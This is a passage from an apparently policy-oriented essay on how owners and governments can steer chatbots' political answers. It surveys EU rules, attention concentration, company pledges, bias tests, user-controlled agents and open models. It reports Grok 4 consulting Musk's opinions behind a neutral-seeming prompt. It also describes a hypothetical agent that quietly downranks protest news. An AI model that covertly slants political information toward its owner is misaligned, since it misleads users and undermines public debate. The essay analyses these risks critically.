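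Other parts of the act require disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious. Developers must also mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that systems already on the market had until 2 December to add these marks. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the extra time did not apply to the rule about telling users. Fines for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

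Under these rules, users learn that a machine wrote the answer, which most people who open ChatGPT already know, but not whether the operator wanted it to favour one side. In Tomaino's experiment, people who believed they were talking to AI were easier to persuade, so the label may offer little protection.

### More chatbots and a wider range of views

*Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (Kuenzler and Schmid, 2025) examines output that systematically favours certain social, cultural or political perspectives, even if nothing in it is false. Kuenzler and Schmid argue that the AI Act and the DSA will reduce this bias only as a by-product, because lawmakers designed both laws for other harms. Stricter rules on content would force companies to act as editors and give governments another way to put pressure on them. Kuenzler and Schmid prefer more competition, which can weaken a dominant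 company without requiring an official to decide which view is right.

Dividing a dominant chatbot's share of attention among rivals could greatly reduce any one owner's power, as measured by Prat's power index. A chatbot with 40% of all attention has an index of 66.7%. If four separately owned rivals split that attention equally, each would have 10% of all attention and an index of 11.1% (0.1 ÷ 0.9). In Prat's worst case, no single owner could then overturn a defeat larger than 55.6% to 44.4%.

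That calculation assumes the other three systems don't favour the same side. If all four leave out the same news, voters are no better off than if one company owned them all, and the combined index is again 66.7%. This could happen without agreement between the owners, because developers train their models on similar text.

Kuenzler and Schmid give another reason why more suppliers may not be enough. Companies profit from holding users' attention and suffer little if those users end up with a one-sided picture. More companies with the same incentive would mainly compete for attention.

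One proposal would give users a say in how companies collect data, train models and evaluate answers. Regulators could act on users' complaints and require changes to a product's design. Outside auditors would test how closely a model's answers match the positions of political parties. Researchers have already built a German benchmark for this.

The proposal is vague about who would speak for the users. Suppose a company let them vote on how its chatbot should discuss immigration. Campaigners would be more likely to take part than people who mainly use the chatbot for recipes, and the result could be as one-sided as an owner's preference. A random sample of users, as in a deliberative poll, would reduce this problem.

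#### Rules for gatekeepers and broadcasters

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) restrains gatekeepers, large companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers. For example, a gatekeeper may not unfairly rank its own products above those of rivals in its search engine, and it needs users' consent to combine their data from different services. Kuenzler and Schmid propose adding language models to the services that the DMA covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the European Commission might be able to name OpenAI a gatekeeper without that change, now that ChatGPT counts as a search engine under the Digital Services Act.

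In July 2026 the European Commission adopted a binding decision on how Google must share search data with rivals. Chatbots with search functions can qualify to receive the data, according to Search Engine Journal. A small company could use it to choose sources better and depend less on a larger company's search tool. This would spread control over retrieval, though the company would still need a language model.

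Older rules on media pluralism are based directly on audience size. German law presumes that a broadcaster has dominant power over opinion if its channels account for 30% of television viewing over a year. One remedy is for the broadcaster to give airtime to independent producers. A similar rule could require the provider of a dominant chatbot to offer an independent organisation's answers about elections. Regulators would first have to agree on how to measure the chatbot's audience. They could use attention share, but on current figures no chatbot is anywhere near 30%.

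The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, requires EU countries to assess how media mergers would affect pluralism. It offers little protection against a company that gains its audience by attracting users, as OpenAI has, because such a company doesn't need a merger.

### What companies have promised

Some developers have published rules for their models. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, tells them not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda and to take an objective point of view by default. In 2025 OpenAI added a commitment not to let its models be used for large-scale manipulation or for eroding participation in civic processes.

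Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to give balanced information on political questions and generally not to volunteer opinions on contested ones. Anthropic also worries, like Hadshar, that AI could let a small group seize power without the cooperation of the many people it would once have needed. The company therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

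A rule that AI models must refuse to help anyone seize power is meant to restore a check that press owners faced, since their reporters could refuse to write. But a company can also train the refusal away, though this would take longer than editing a system prompt and more employees would know about it. The rule also works best against flagrant requests. If a model were instructed to mention job losses more often when users ask about a merger, neither the model nor a person would recognise that as a seizure of power.

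#### Published prompts and bias tests

Anthropic and xAI publish system prompts for their chatbots. This makes edits easier to trace, but a prompt may not reveal how a model behaves. Grok 4's prompt read as neutral while the model was looking up Musk's opinions. Outsiders also can't be sure that a published prompt is complete.

In November 2025 Anthropic released a test of political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair take opposite political sides on the same subject, such as asking for an essay for a policy and an essay against it. Another model judges whether the two answers are equally helpful. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, Grok 4 scored 96% and GPT-5 scored 89%. A month earlier, OpenAI had reported that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. That percentage includes answers on nonpolitical subjects, such as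 recipes and spreadsheets, so it understates how often bias appears in answers about politics.

Anthropic published the method for its neutrality test, so others can repeat it. But the scores don't establish whether a model is neutral. While Grok 4 scored well on Anthropic's test, a later version of Grok mostly chose Republicans in Convovo's test. A company that designs its own test may happen to choose a task that suits its model.

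#### Who could hold an owner to these promises?

The owner of an AI system can rewrite its rules, as xAI did in July 2025 when it changed Grok's instructions several times within two weeks. An owner's promise therefore protects users only if it can be enforced by someone the owner can't overrule.

| Who | What they could do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Refuse, resign or go to a journalist | One willing person may be enough to edit a system prompt |
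| A board or trust | Remove executives who break the rules | An owner may control the board |
| Customers | Leave | They have to notice the slant first |
| Consumer protection agencies | Treat a secretly broken promise as deception | The company can promise less |
| Auditors under the DSA | Check the measures on which OpenAI relies | They audit once a year, and their remit may not extend to conversation |

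Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could put pressure on the company's executives, but at xAI Musk has the final say. Consumer protection law looks more useful for a company like xAI because it applies regardless of who controls the company.

The dispute over the FTC's proposal showed that agencies can enforce a specific promise, such as never instructing the chatbot to favour a political party, more easily than a general one. But companies have less reason to make promises they could be punished for breaking, so lawmakers might have to require such promises.

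### Agents that answer to their users

A personal agent could work for its user as a lawyer works for a client. It would choose and rank what she sees according to her instructions, warn her if another system seemed to be steering her, and hide her habits from companies that track them. It could also fetch material from large platforms, so she could use them without accepting their feeds.

Such agents might also help people act together. In the example of 300 tenants who each ask a chatbot about mould, their agents could discover that the tenants have the same landlord and, with the tenants' permission, put them in touch with each other.

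This proposal would give users control over their agents' defaults and memory, which operators now largely control. There is little evidence of how well it would work, because the most widely used agents belong to large companies. A user-controlled agent would also need a language model, and would inherit any slant from that model's training. Users could protect themselves if they could move their stored notes to an agent with a different model, but operators have little commercial reason to make this easy.

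Independent agents are also difficult to fund. An agent that depends on advertising has to please advertisers, while one that charges its users may be too expensive for many of them. A few large companies also tend to dominate digital markets, so independent agents might need public support or a legal right to connect to the big platforms.

Some users would tell their agents to hide every opinion they dislike. Because this would be the users' own choice, it would not give an owner power over them, but public debate could still suffer. People should also be careful about letting agents take part in politics for them. If agents negotiated a town's budget for its residents, the residents might learn as little about one another's reasons as users of the Habermas Machine do.

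### Open and publicly funded models

Peter (2025), in *How LLM Alignment Can Help Counteract Big Tech's Centralization of Power*, compares today's developers with the London guild that held a near-monopoly on printing in England for almost two centuries. Peter argues that companies steer their models mainly through post-training, so other people could use the same technique to take back some control.

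Organizations could build their own chatbots from an open-weight model. Full post-training is expensive, but cheaper methods leave most of the model's billions of numbers unchanged and train only a small set, often newly added. An association of doctors could use such a method to build a chatbot that relies on trusted sources about vaccines, and a government could offer one with checked information about voting.

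There is already some evidence that outsiders can limit a developer's control by retraining its model. Soon after DeepSeek released a model, the American company Perplexity retrained it to remove Chinese censorship. But outsiders can also retrain a model to explain how to build a bomb, as Peter acknowledges. Retraining may not remove leanings from pre-training, and reaching a large audience requires expensive computers.

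Publicly funded models could open training to outside scrutiny. In September 2025 two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released a language model called Apertus. They published its weights, training data and methods. Someone who finds a slant in Apertus can search the training text for the cause, which outsiders can't do with ChatGPT or Grok.

A government that pays for a model may want it to give favourable answers, as Italian state television's change of coverage under Berlusconi suggests. Publishing the data makes interference easier to detect, and people who have already downloaded the model can keep using the old version. Neither protection helps much if most people still use a commercial chatbot.

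### Publishing what governments ask for

Governments can also influence commercial chatbots, and users rarely learn about it. Since 2010, Google has published figures on government requests to remove content. The EU's Digital Services Act requires search engines and platforms to report how many orders they receive from EU authorities, including orders to act against illegal content. AI companies could publish a similar record of every request from an official to change a model's training, instructions, sources or answers.

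Such a record would help with the problem in *Murthy v. Missouri*, where the plaintiffs lost partly because they could not link officials' pressure to the platforms' decisions. Suppose a minister's adviser phoned a developer to complain about its chatbot's answers on hospital waiting times, and the answers changed a week later. A dated entry for the call would let journalists compare the answers before and after it, and would give a court evidence to examine.

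A company that discloses government requests might leave some out. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring officials to record their own contacts with developers, so that the two records could be compared. Governments may have good reasons to keep some requests secret, for example during a terrorism investigation, but the company could still publish the number of such requests and add details later. Disclosure works less well when a company changes its model without being asked, for example in the hope of winning a government contract, because there is no request to report.

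### What remains out of reach

The measures now in force or close to it cover some control points much better than others:

| Control point | Closest existing measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The AI Act requires a public summary | The summary doesn't show how the data affect political answers |
| Post-training | The AI Act's duty to assess large-scale manipulation | A mild slant towards one party or policy |
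| System prompt | Voluntary publication | Operators that publish nothing, and instructions they leave out |
| Retrieval | The DSA's rules for ChatGPT's searches | Operators below the threshold, and changes too brief for a yearly audit |
| Output filters | Possibly the DSA, if the refusal concerns a search | Refusals in ordinary conversation |
| Agent defaults and memory | The DSA's right to recommendations without profiling, if it covers agents | Priorities that the operator sets for everyone |

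The legal measures in the table apply in the EU, so most of the world's users can't rely on them. Even in the EU, no current measure clearly covers a mild political slant that an operator adds through post-training, or the choices a personal agent makes without its user seeing them. Both are also among the hardest things for outsiders to detect.

In the earlier example, an agent ranked reports of data centre protests low in its users' morning news. Its operator could do this without lying, refusing a request or hiding that the agent was AI. If the agent fell outside the DSA's strictest tier, the operator probably wouldn't be required to tell anyone about the ranking.
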